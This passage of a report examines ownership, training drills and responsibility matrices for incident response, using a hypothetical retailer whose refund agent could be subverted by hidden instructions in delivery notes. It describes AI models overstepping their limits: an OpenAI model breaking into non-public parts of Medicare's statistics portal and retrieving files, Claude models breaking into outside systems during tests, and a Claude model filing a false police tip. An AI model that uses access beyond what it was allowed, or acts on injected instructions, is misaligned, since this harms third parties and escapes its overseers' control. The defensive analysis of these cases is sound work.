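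For one type of asset, scheduled data pipelines, Facebook had about 100,000 assets and recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. If one asset in ten changes owner every four months, the share that still has its original owner after a year is

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

At that rate, a retailer that listed the owners of 50 agents in January and never revised the list would have about 14 wrong names by the following January. This estimate is rough because Facebook was making a special effort to improve its ownership records at the time, so some of the changes probably corrected names that had long been wrong.

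Facebook also accepted groups as owners. In practice, its two most important types of owner were individuals and on-call rotations, in which engineers take turns responding. A rotation continues when an engineer leaves, and its schedule shows who must respond at any given time. This makes a rotation well suited to carrying out an urgent procedure, even if one person owns the procedure.

Ahlgren and colleagues wrote that security and reliability depend crucially on well-defined ownership. Their figures show how quickly owners change, but we can't tell from them how much damage an outdated name does, because the study didn't compare how often assets with accurate and inaccurate ownership records failed.

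Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, studied an organisation of about 75 people that didn't use the standard owner labels on its cloud resources. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, had AI agents search tickets, code history, activity logs and staff directories for people connected with 100 resources, such as load balancers and certificates. After checking the evidence, they had 230 links between a person and a resource, about 2.3 per resource. The records identified the person as the resource's owner or creator in only 49 of these links. Most of the other links were to people who had built, changed or run the resource.

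Old records also led to people who could no longer help. Of the 12 suggestions from the researchers' main system that failed the check, eight were people who had left the organisation or didn't appear in its directories. But for 99 of the 100 resources, the system found someone still at the organisation with a confirmed connection to the resource. Staff could usually have found out who could fix something, but they would have had to search several systems during an incident. In this organisation, missing labels were therefore more likely to delay a repair than to prevent it.

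### Noticing a problem without the power to fix it

An employee in the retailer's call centre may notice five refunds going to the same card in one evening. They can't turn off the refund tool, and the plan doesn't list anyone to call. They tell a supervisor, who tells the IT help desk, which tells the duty engineer. If each message gets through 80% of the time, the engineer hears about the problem only 51% of the time.

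Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Make notifications great again*, tested whether security warnings should go to the person with the strongest reason to act. They looked for nameservers, the computers that translate website names into network addresses, with an insecure setting. They sent some warnings to the operators, who could change the setting, and others to the operators' customers, who owned the website names. The customers had more to lose from an attack but had to ask the operator to change the setting. Warning the operators directly led to better results.

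This supports defining an owner by authority as well as responsibility. The researchers also let some recipients see the flaw demonstrated on their own system. These demonstrations were no more effective than ordinary messages, which suggests that lack of proof wasn't the recipients' main difficulty.

### Duties that fall between two organisations

If the retailer discovers that its model provider leaks customers' data, it can't order the provider's engineers to fix the leak, and it may not know who they are. Researchers who find flaws in strangers' websites face a similar problem. They have run experiments in which they warned some organisations, left others unwarned for comparison, and counted how many flaws were fixed.

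Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, warned thousands of parties about flaws in their networks. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language. Some warnings went straight to the contact listed for a network, and others went to a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which can pass warnings on. Direct warnings with the details in the message itself worked best, and network operators who received them made significantly more repairs than those in the comparison group. However, most contacts did nothing, many repairs were incomplete, and repeating the warning didn't help.

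A second experiment, *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), separates warnings that never arrived from those that people read but didn't act on. The researchers sent 35,832 reports about flaws in web applications, and only 2,064 (5.8%) reached their recipients. When an application's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Out of every 1,000 reports, then, about 942 never arrived and 35 arrived but didn't lead to a repair.

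These figures suggest that a warning fails mostly because it doesn't reach anyone responsible, but also that better delivery alone would leave most flaws unrepaired. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still open to attack. About a quarter had become safe, and most of those would have become safe without a warning, because the comparison group did only slightly worse. If every report had reached its reader, and all readers had behaved like the few who were reached, the share of repairs would have risen from about 25% to 40%. The true gain could be smaller, since people who read security reports from strangers are probably more careful than those who miss them.

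Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, tried different ways to deliver security warnings for more than 24,000 domains. Spam filters stopped some emails, and some recipients didn't trust the sender. Phone calls and social media offered no clear improvement over email. Some operators they surveyed knew about a flaw and still hesitated to fix it, a problem that better contact details can't solve.

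In most earlier studies, researchers wrote to contacts in public registers or to standard mailboxes, according to *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021). A standard mailbox, such as a "security@" address, gives senders somewhere to write but doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the messages.

Experiments with comparison groups are the best available evidence on whether it matters who receives a warning, but they apply most directly to messages between organisations. Inside the retailer, an engineer knows the sender of an alert and has less reason to suspect fraud, so the share of alerts that arrive should be far higher than 5.8%. The experiments compared addresses and channels, but didn't compare a named owner with a team that shares the same duty.

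### Code with many authors

The studies of software quality often cited in favour of clear ownership don't measure responsibility for a procedure. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues measured ownership of components in Windows Vista and Windows 7 by the share of changes each component's main developer had made and by the number of contributors with little experience of the component. Both measures were related to faults found before release and failures found afterwards. Components without a clear main developer were more likely to have defects.

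The result has held up only partly elsewhere. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Vista with two open-source programs, the Eclipse programming environment and the Firefox browser. It found a relationship between ownership and quality in all three, but the strength depended on how each project developed its software. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later study at Microsoft, describes an open-source replication by Foucault and colleagues that cast doubt on the general idea. Gilat and colleagues, reviewing this research, also note that different ways of measuring ownership identify different owners. For instance, most contributors to a module may have reviewed its code without writing any.

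Even where having many developers is strongly associated with poor code quality, it might not be the cause. Code that is difficult or full of faults needs more repairs, so more developers may work on it. Researchers can adjust for the code's size and complexity, but they can't easily rule out every other difference between pieces of code without randomly assigning developers to them.

The studies also don't record who had to respond when the software failed. The engineer who wrote 90% of the retailer's prompt injection filter may have moved to another team and have no duty to respond to its alerts, and the procedure's owner may do the job well without having written any of the filter. Knowing the system probably helps an owner, but authorship doesn't reliably show who is accountable.

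### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 seems at first to be a clear example of a message without an owner. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the company had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures and found a way into non-public parts of Medicare's statistics portal, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

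The timeline below comes mostly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The date Services Australia first contacted OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian reporting.

| Date in Australia | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. | OpenAI's agent breaks into the portal | |
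| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check | 35.5 hours |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency informs Australia's signals intelligence agency | 4 days |
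| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 4 days |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 3 days |

The shared inbox accounts for very little of the delay. Services Australia read the email about 84 days after the breach, and the email had been unread for only a day and a half, less than 2% of that time. The security team checked the inbox daily, as planned, though a daily check is slow for a report of a break-in.

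The longest part of the delay was the time OpenAI took to notice the breach. The company discovered it only when it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July. Nobody could have reported the breach before then, no matter how clearly OpenAI had assigned the duty to report. Services Australia had not detected the intrusion either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed it might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email.

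Kwon said OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. OpenAI later concluded that it should have made contact sooner, even with partial information. This failure differs from one where a task goes undone because everyone expects a colleague to do it. An owner of the reporting procedure might also have waited if the procedure allowed them to hold off until they were certain.

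The notice was inaccurate despite the extra time. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its later public statement, which Gibson reproduces, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A sender who waits for complete facts can therefore delay a warning by weeks and still get an important fact wrong.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response. It also added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, and Kwon promised to inform affected parties earlier and through the right channels. These changes match the faults OpenAI described, which did not include a procedure without a named owner.

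Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's handling of the incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It judged the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also found that the government had designed and tested its incident processes for malicious attacks, not for an AI system that broke in while looking for statistics. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so the government as a whole didn't consider its wider consequences early on. The review called for faster information sharing between agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who already had a coordinating role.

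The review's summary doesn't attribute the delay to a missing owner. Its account is consistent with nobody having adapted the procedure to a new situation, which can happen whether or not the procedure has an owner. The gaps ANAO found in Services Australia's procedures two years earlier could have slowed the response, but neither the timeline nor the summary shows that they did.

### Anthropic's incidents

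In September of the same year, Anthropic published an assessment of four comparable cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

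A company can misconfigure a test because nobody is responsible for checking the test's network connections, or because a named engineer checks them and makes a mistake. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with both, so these cases aren't evidence for or against assigning owners.

In a separate incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic reported the case in October along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

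The two-month delay covers both detection and reporting. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for most of that time, the delay was mainly a monitoring problem. If staff knew early and passed the report from person to person, unclear ownership would be a much more likely cause. We can't tell which happened from the length of the delay. In either case, cutting off internet access would reduce the risk of further false tips.

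### Telling a missing owner from other causes

When a procedure fails, an investigator can often narrow down the cause by tracing the warning to where it stopped and finding out what happened there. The table applies this to a night when the refund agent pays wrongful refunds and nobody turns off the tool.

| Possible cause | What the retailer's records would show | A change that should help if this is the cause |
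|---|---|---|
| Missing monitoring | No alert before the losses appeared in the accounts | Better detection, with the same people in the same roles |
| No owner | An alert that arrived, and recipients who each expected someone else to respond | One named person on duty, with no extra staff or tools |
| Too few staff | A named engineer who saw the alert while dealing with something more urgent | A second engineer, or less other work |
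| Bad incentives | A named engineer with enough time and access who chose to wait | A different reward or penalty for stopping refunds |

Several causes can be present at once. A company short of staff may leave a post empty, which leaves that post's procedures without an owner. A manager may avoid assigning a risky task because whoever accepts it can expect to be blamed. The last column is therefore a better guide than the records alone, because changing only one cause shows how much it contributed.

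Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, made this kind of change to incentives with an internet provider whose customers had equipment that attackers could misuse. The provider cut some customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem, sent others only an email, and didn't contact the rest. Of the customers it cut off, 87% solved the problem, compared with 76% of those it only emailed and just over half of the rest.

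The email alone therefore made a difference of up to 26 percentage points, and the penalty added about 11 more. The provider knew which customer had each device, so it mostly avoided the difficulty of finding the right person, which had defeated the large email campaigns. In this setting, telling an identifiable person mattered more than punishing inaction, though both helped. The result may not carry over to companies. A home user doesn't need a manager's permission to fix a device, and many of the problems in the group that wasn't contacted went away because the devices were only sometimes online.

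Staffing is harder to assess from these sources. Services Australia's team began triage of OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon but didn't start to validate the flaw until Monday, although the agency had a 24-hour operations centre. Analysts there continued the investigation on Monday night. This suggests that the email was slow to reach people who were available, but the published timeline doesn't show how much other work they had that weekend. Without workload records, an observer can easily mistake an overloaded team for one without an owner, because the alert goes unanswered in both cases.

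The retailer could test whether ownership matters by running 40 unannounced drills of the emergency stop over a year. It would send the alert to the team's shared address in half the drills, chosen at random, and to one named engineer on duty in the other half. The engineers, shifts, access and alert would stay the same. If the named engineer met the ten-minute deadline in 19 of 20 drills and the team in 13 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

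This comparison keeps monitoring, staffing and pay the same, so none of them could explain the gap. The retailer would also have to give everyone the same training, or the test would partly measure skill. Even a clear result would apply only to urgent tasks that take a few minutes. To test the same thing for a yearly review of the incident plan, the retailer would need to follow many procedures for several years, and the owners would change during that time.

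## Does training staff make security procedures work?

A named engineer with the power to stop refunds can still miss the ten-minute deadline if they have never used the emergency stop and have to look for it. Standards and laws mostly address this risk by requiring training. But two large workplace trials of the most common kind of security course found small benefits or none, so the retailer needs better evidence of competence than an attendance list.

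### What the rules require

The first of ETSI's 13 principles requires organisations to include AI security in their training programme, keep that content up to date (5.1.1-1) and tailor it to each person's role (5.1.1-1.1). At the retailer, the duty engineer would learn to stop the agent, while call-centre staff would learn what a manipulated refund looks like. An assessor can compare the courses with the list of roles, but these provisions don't require anyone to show afterwards that they can do the task. Provision 5.2.2-5 comes closer because it requires a test of the incident plan, but ETSI doesn't specify who has to take part, so the plan's author could test it alone.

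One of FedRAMP's indicators, KSI-CED-RAT, calls for providers to keep reviewing how effective their training is for all employees, high-risk roles, engineers, and staff who handle incidents or disaster recovery. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked eight more controls from NIST's catalogue to this indicator, including two on simulated events in training. But the indicator doesn't define "effective", so one provider could review quiz scores while another times its engineers in a drill.

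The EU AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers every company that provides or deploys an AI system, including the retailer. It originally required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, weakened this to measures that "support the development of AI literacy". Companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reasons are that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. A company can therefore comply by offering a suitable course, even if some of its staff learn little.

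Article 26(2) is stricter but covers only high-risk systems. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The 2026 amendments kept this wording but moved the duty's start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly.

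The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but Article 26(2) is still a useful guide for the retailer because it lists competence and training separately. A course certificate proves only training, while an engineer who stops the agent at night without asking permission also demonstrates competence and authority.

### Two trials of phishing training

Most large trials of security training concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to reveal a password or open a harmful file. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one.

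Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied training for employees who fall for simulated phishing emails. The study ran for 15 months at a company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. More than 14,000 employees each received eight simulated emails, but only half of the employees saw a training page if they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the other half.

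A false sense of security may explain this result. Of the surveyed employees who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. These answers don't prove that explanation. The training was voluntary, so the trial didn't test the effect of a compulsory course.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a similar trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital group. The researchers randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each person one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in four of the groups saw one of four kinds of training page if they clicked the link, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

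The table gives the share of recipients who clicked. The figures for trained staff are simple averages of the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

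Training lowered the average by 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences such as the email and the month, put the odds of clicking 9.5% lower for trained staff. This effect is unlikely to be chance, but it does little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. If an attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently, the chance of at least one click is

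$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^{20} \approx 95\% \qquad\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.120)^{20} \approx 92\%$$

without and with training.

The choice of email affected click rates much more than the training did. A company could send the vacation email in January and the password email in June, see clicks fall from 31% to under 2%, and credit the drop to a course that had no effect. Ho and colleagues note that some earlier workplace studies reported large improvements over time but had no untrained group for comparison.

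The hospital group also requires every employee to take a general security course once a year. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This is weaker evidence than the trial because everybody had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. The course could have had a benefit that was as large after twelve months as after one, but earlier studies make this unlikely. In some of them, people's scores on security tests fell back to their starting level within four to five months, and in one within a month.

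### Why the courses did so little

In the hospital trial, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. By contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training in one of the laboratory studies that found it effective. The hospital trial casts doubt on ETSI's claim that sending security updates through several channels "will ensure broad dissemination and understanding among the staff". Sending an update through both a newsletter and a bulletin may reach more people, but it doesn't make them read it.

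Staff who completed an interactive exercise with questions about an example email had 19% lower odds of clicking later than staff who received the exercise but didn't finish it. Careful people may simply be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think this is probably not the whole explanation, because people who finished a page of plain text did no better than those who didn't. But finishing the text took only a click at the bottom of the page, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so completing the exercise may be a stronger sign of a careful person. A trial could settle this by giving some employees paid time to finish the exercise and comparing everyone offered that time with everyone who wasn't.

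The evidence for making training compulsory is poor. Ho and colleagues cite a later study by Lain and others in which compulsory training and rewards brought no improvement. Trained staff in that study also did no better than staff who were only warned about the consequences of failing again, so much of the benefit may come from the reminder. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of a US healthcare organisation that required employees who had failed at least five tests to take an intensive course. These employees still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards, but this is weak evidence about the course because a group that starts far behind can improve a lot and still be behind.

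A study of 7,089 South Korean organisations, also cited by Ho and colleagues, found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. Organisations that pay for more training probably spend more on other protections too, so this correlation is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

### Warnings and reports

Lain and colleagues had better results with warnings placed on the suspicious emails themselves. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw a short warning and 893 among those who saw a detailed one. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. A warning appears when the employee has to decide, so they don't have to remember earlier training. The retailer could similarly place a warning, such as "This order's delivery note contains instructions", above the button staff use to approve large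 refunds.

Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30% to 40% came within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, between eight and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. So a workforce can detect an attack quickly even if most people miss it. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 a day by hand.

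Employees who were praised for correct reports went on to report more, but the praise may not fully explain the difference. Only employees who had made at least one correct report could be praised, and frequent reporters are more likely to have made one.

With a similar button, the call-centre employee who notices five refunds going to one card could alert the duty engineer without going through a supervisor and a help desk. They wouldn't need to be certain that something was wrong, because the engineer can check the refunds.

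### How far the phishing results apply

The phishing trials are most relevant to tasks where a busy person has to spot one harmful item among many harmless ones, while an attacker tries to make it look ordinary. The reviewer who examines 200 refunds a day has this kind of task. The retailer shouldn't expect a yearly course to make that reviewer much better at it, and should plant wrongful refunds to measure whether the course helped.

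The results also apply directly to the supervisors whose accounts can issue refunds, since a thief could send them phishing emails. Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may be a better investment than courses. For example, a password manager fills in a password only on the correct website, so it can protect a supervisor who doesn't notice a site is fake.

Stopping the agent is different from spotting a phishing email. An alert tells the engineer that something is wrong, the steps are known in advance, and the attacker doesn't control what the emergency stop looks like. Only a few people need the skill, so it's practical for the retailer to let each of them practise. The poor results of phishing courses are therefore only weak evidence that practising the stop would fail. Neither trial tested anything like it, so the results don't show that practice works either. Drills are useful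 in both cases, because they measure whether the engineer can stop the agent even if they teach the engineer nothing.

### From "staff shall be trained" to a drill

The retailer's policy might say "Staff shall be trained in incident response," which an attendance list is enough to satisfy. A requirement that tests competence could read "When the monitoring service sends an alert about wrongful refunds, the duty engineer shall complete the four steps below within their time limits." The remaining fields, such as the owner and the action on failure, follow the template used for other requirements.

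For the drill, testers place 12 dummy orders and use the agent's account to request refunds on them. The refunds are directed to test cards, which the payment gateway never pays. The testers then trigger the normal alert at a time the engineer doesn't know, and keep sending a refund request every 15 seconds so that the gateway's record shows when the stop takes effect.

| Step | Time limit after the alert | Evidence | Likely problem if only this step fails |
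|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alert | 3 minutes | The alert service's record | The engineer was asleep, busy or out of reach |
| Halt refunds | 10 minutes | The first request that the gateway rejects | Missing access, too little practice or fear of lost sales |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | 20 minutes | Test calls with the old key, which the refund tool and the order database must both reject | A plan that omits one of the systems |
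| Preserve the log | 30 minutes | A copy that the agent's account can't change, with entries for all 12 dummy refunds | A restart that erased records, or unclear instructions |

The time limits are examples, but the retailer can check them against how much money it could lose. The agent handles about 69 conversations a minute. If an attack made it issue a €100 refund in every conversation, the retailer would lose almost €7,000 a minute, or about €69,000 by the ten-minute limit. If the retailer can't bear that loss, it needs a shorter limit or an automatic stop, because more training won't get a sleeping engineer to a keyboard in one minute.

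Measuring each step separately shows whether training could help. An engineer who acknowledges the alert after one minute but needs 14 minutes to halt refunds may benefit from practice, provided they had the right access. One who acknowledges it after nine minutes and halts refunds 30 seconds later already knows the procedure, so the retailer should look at the alert's volume, the rota and the engineer's other work.

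The order of the last two steps may have to change. If the agent's software keeps recent conversations only in memory, restarting it with a new key could erase the evidence of the attack, so the engineer should copy the log before restarting anything. A good way to find such gaps is to give the plan to an engineer who didn't write it and watch where they hesitate.

A drill on the live system causes little disruption. The agent issues about 2,000 legitimate refunds a day, so a 30-minute stop delays around 42 of them. Revoking the real key adds little work, because the retailer has to replace it every 30 days anyway and can count the drill as a scheduled replacement. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, a coordinator should end the drill and record a failure. Leaving that drill out of the results would make the procedure look more reliable than it is.

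Engineers also need to practise without being assessed. A new engineer can rehearse in a test environment with a colleague's help and join the rota after completing all four steps alone. The retailer should keep the results of unannounced drills out of pay reviews, or engineers may try to find out the dates in advance. The hospital group gave its staff a similar assurance about the phishing tests.

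### When there are too few trained people

Training can't fill an empty post. A week has 168 hours. If an engineer works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks of the year, they cover an average of about 34 hours a week, so one post that is staffed day and night takes

$$\frac{168}{40 \times 44/52} \approx 5$$

engineers. If two of the five leave, the other three can cover only about 102 hours without overtime. The remaining 66 hours have no engineer, however well the three perform in drills.

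An on-call rota, in which engineers sleep at home and respond to alerts, needs fewer people, but it slows responses and can exhaust a small team. The "necessary support" in Article 26(2) could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work, but the Act sets no number. The retailer can set its own requirement, for example that at least five engineers have passed a drill in the past three months. Checking this requirement would reveal a shortage before an incident, whereas a report that "100% of duty engineers are trained" would still be true if only one engineer were left.

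### What one successful drill leaves open

After one successful drill, the same calculation as for failed attacks gives a lower bound of only 5% for the success rate, at 95% confidence. Four successes in a row raise the bound to 47%, 12 raise it to 78%, and 29 raise it to 90%. If each of five engineers does a drill every three months, the retailer runs 20 a year and needs about 17 months to reach 29.

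Recorded times provide useful information much sooner than pass counts. Four drills that took between three and five minutes and four that took between nine and ten all count as passes, but the first set leaves a comfortable margin, while the second suggests that a small delay would cause a failure.

These figures hold only if drills are independent, but the same people and conditions recur. If the most experienced engineer succeeds in twelve drills, the retailer learns little about the other four engineers. Office hours make up only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a team that runs every drill during the working day leaves about three-quarters of the week untested. The retailer can avoid this by choosing drill times at random from the whole week, but it should also make sure that each engineer gets a turn.

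The alert in a drill is usually clearer than a real one. It arrives once and names the problem, while a real attack may begin with a few puzzling complaints during another outage. The retailer can make some drills less obvious, but it shouldn't directly compare times from harder drills with times from easier ones, just as it can't compare a phishing test that uses an obvious email with one that fools a third of the staff.

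A drill that starts with an artificial alert doesn't test whether the monitoring service would have noticed the attack. Once or twice a year, the testers can plant wrongful refunds and leave the live system to detect them. If no alert arrives, the retailer should attribute the failure to monitoring rather than to the engineer. The retailer also has to repeat the drill if it moves the emergency stop to another console.

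## How should ownership be assigned and kept current?

Drill results reflect how the engineers who took part performed, so they lose their value when those engineers change jobs or a supplier takes over part of the work. The retailer needs a record of who is responsible for each task, on its own staff and at its suppliers, and a way to keep that record up to date.

### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix lists tasks and shows each person's role in them. The most common version is called RACI, after its four roles. One or more responsible people do the work. Each task has exactly one accountable person, who owns it and can also be a responsible person. Consulted people give advice before the team acts, and informed people hear about the action afterwards.

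When only one person is accountable for the emergency stop, the duty engineer knows whose decision to follow. Suppose the head of customer operations wants refunds to continue during a sale, while the head of security wants to stop them. If both are accountable, the engineer has to wait until they agree.

The matrix below covers a weekend when hidden instructions in delivery notes trigger 300 wrongful refunds. The agent's software sends text to the model provider and runs on servers that the retailer rents from a cloud host. The real document would list a name beside each of the retailer's job titles.

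| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt refunds | Duty engineer | Head of customer operations | Nobody | Head of security |
| Revoke the agent's keys | Duty engineer | Head of security | Nobody | Model provider, cloud host |
| Keep the text that the model read and wrote | (blank) | (blank) | Model provider, cloud host | Head of security |
| Work out how the attack succeeded | Security team | Head of security | Model provider, cloud host | Head of customer operations |
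| Decide whether to notify customers and authorities | Legal team | Head of legal | Head of security | Head of customer operations |
| Restart the agent | Duty engineer | Head of customer operations | Head of security | Model provider |

The two urgent tasks require no consultation, because each consultation could delay them. If the engineer had to reach three advisers at night, and each had an independent 70% chance of answering in time, there would be only a 34% chance of all three doing so.

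The blank row is easy to miss because every other row looks complete. To find out how the attack worked, the security team needs the exact text that the model received, including the delivery notes. Each company keeps some records and believes that another keeps the rest:

| Company | What it keeps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Refund requests and amounts, but no conversations, to limit the personal data it holds | The provider stores everything sent to its model |
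| Model provider | Conversations for 30 days | The retailer saves whatever it needs for longer |
| Cloud host | Logins and network connections, but not the contents of encrypted messages | The retailer and the provider log their own application |

If the retailer discovers the fraud after 45 days, nobody has the text. Delays this long happen, as in the Medicare case, where Services Australia read OpenAI's email about 84 days after the breach.

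To find this gap, the retailer can choose a dummy order from 60 days ago and ask for the exact text that the model read. Asking each supplier whether it keeps logs would probably not reveal the gap, since all three companies could truthfully answer yes. The retailer can then make the head of security accountable for keeping the text that the model reads. At 20 kilobytes a conversation, 13 months of records take up about 800 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Protecting so much personal data is harder, so the retailer may decide to keep full text only for conversations in which the agent requests a refund.

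The retailer can list the provider in the matrix as responsible for investigating a weakness in the model, but this binds the provider only if their contract contains the same duty. For each task assigned to the provider, the retailer should also have an accountable person of its own to enforce the contract.

### How standards divide duties among organisations

ETSI assigns duties to data custodians as well as to developers and system operators. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data that a system uses. The retailer is also a data custodian because it controls the order database.

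For most principles, ETSI indicates which groups are primarily responsible, but none of its provisions requires an organisation to name a person. Principle 4 is titled "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", yet its provisions concern technical means of oversight, outputs that people can assess, and warnings about prohibited uses. The retailer could meet all of these provisions without deciding who is responsible.

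The groups can also overlap. ETSI makes system operators responsible for logging, and that group includes both companies that deploy an AI system and contractors that deploy one for them. If the retailer hired a contractor to install and run the agent, both would have the duty to log, and each could leave it to the other. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that contracts with cloud companies support the requirements on infrastructure, which include the incident plan. Those contracts would be a good place to settle who keeps which records.

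The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) divides duties control by control among five roles: model providers, orchestrated service providers (which run the platforms between models and applications), application providers, AI customers and cloud service providers. The retailer is an application provider to its shoppers and an AI customer of the model provider. The spreadsheet records ownership for each control, and the current version still does, according to Bregkou. *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a review of the first version in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes some controls as belonging to the model provider, some to the customer and some to both.

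These entries give the typical owner, but a particular contract may differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* describes an additional column in the older matrix for cloud services, where a supplier can enter who owns each control for its own product. The retailer should ask its provider for this information, because knowing who typically owns a log doesn't help if this provider deletes it.

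An auditor using the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) would probably find the gap in the retailer's records. The guidelines direct auditors to check that the customer collects logs of its use of the provider's interface, and that its data policies cover model inputs, outputs and prompt history. They also call for a review of shared responsibilities at least once a year or when a service changes significantly. But under the control on timely incident response, they mistakenly tell the customer's auditor to confirm that the application provider has documented procedures, so an auditor who followed them literally could check the wrong company.

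The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, gives the clearest rule in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026): each component of an AI system has "exactly one accountable party". The framework groups these components into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider). It also describes eight kinds of participant, such as application developers and data providers.

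CoSAI uses the example of a prompt injection attack that extracts personal data from a customer chatbot. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for input checks and limits on data access, and the deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data and maintaining incident procedures. Investigators can then look for the control that failed in each layer and its owner, instead of arguing over which company caused the whole incident.

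The rule fails in two cases that matter for the refund agent. CoSAI's table of who is accountable for each kind of text a model receives lists retrieved documents as "Shared" for companies that build their own application on a managed platform. Delivery notes reach the agent as retrieved text, so no single party is accountable for the most likely route for a hidden instruction. CoSAI also has application developers and agent platform suppliers share accountability for highly autonomous agents, such as those that work alone and leave only exceptions to people. This would apply to the refund agent if the retailer moved it to a rented agent platform.

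Logs are a weak point too. CoSAI lists what organisations should record about an agent, including its tool calls and their parameters. The list omits what the tools return, which is where the agent would find a hidden instruction. It also doesn't specify who must keep the records, although a later table lists them as evidence from the application developer and the agent platform's supplier.

CoSAI has not reported a trial of the framework, and it leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts. The retailer can still use the framework's layers to find missing entries by going through them with each supplier and asking who is responsible for every component. For delivery notes, the retailer should replace "Shared" with one of its own people, since only the retailer can decide what text its order database accepts and shows to the agent.

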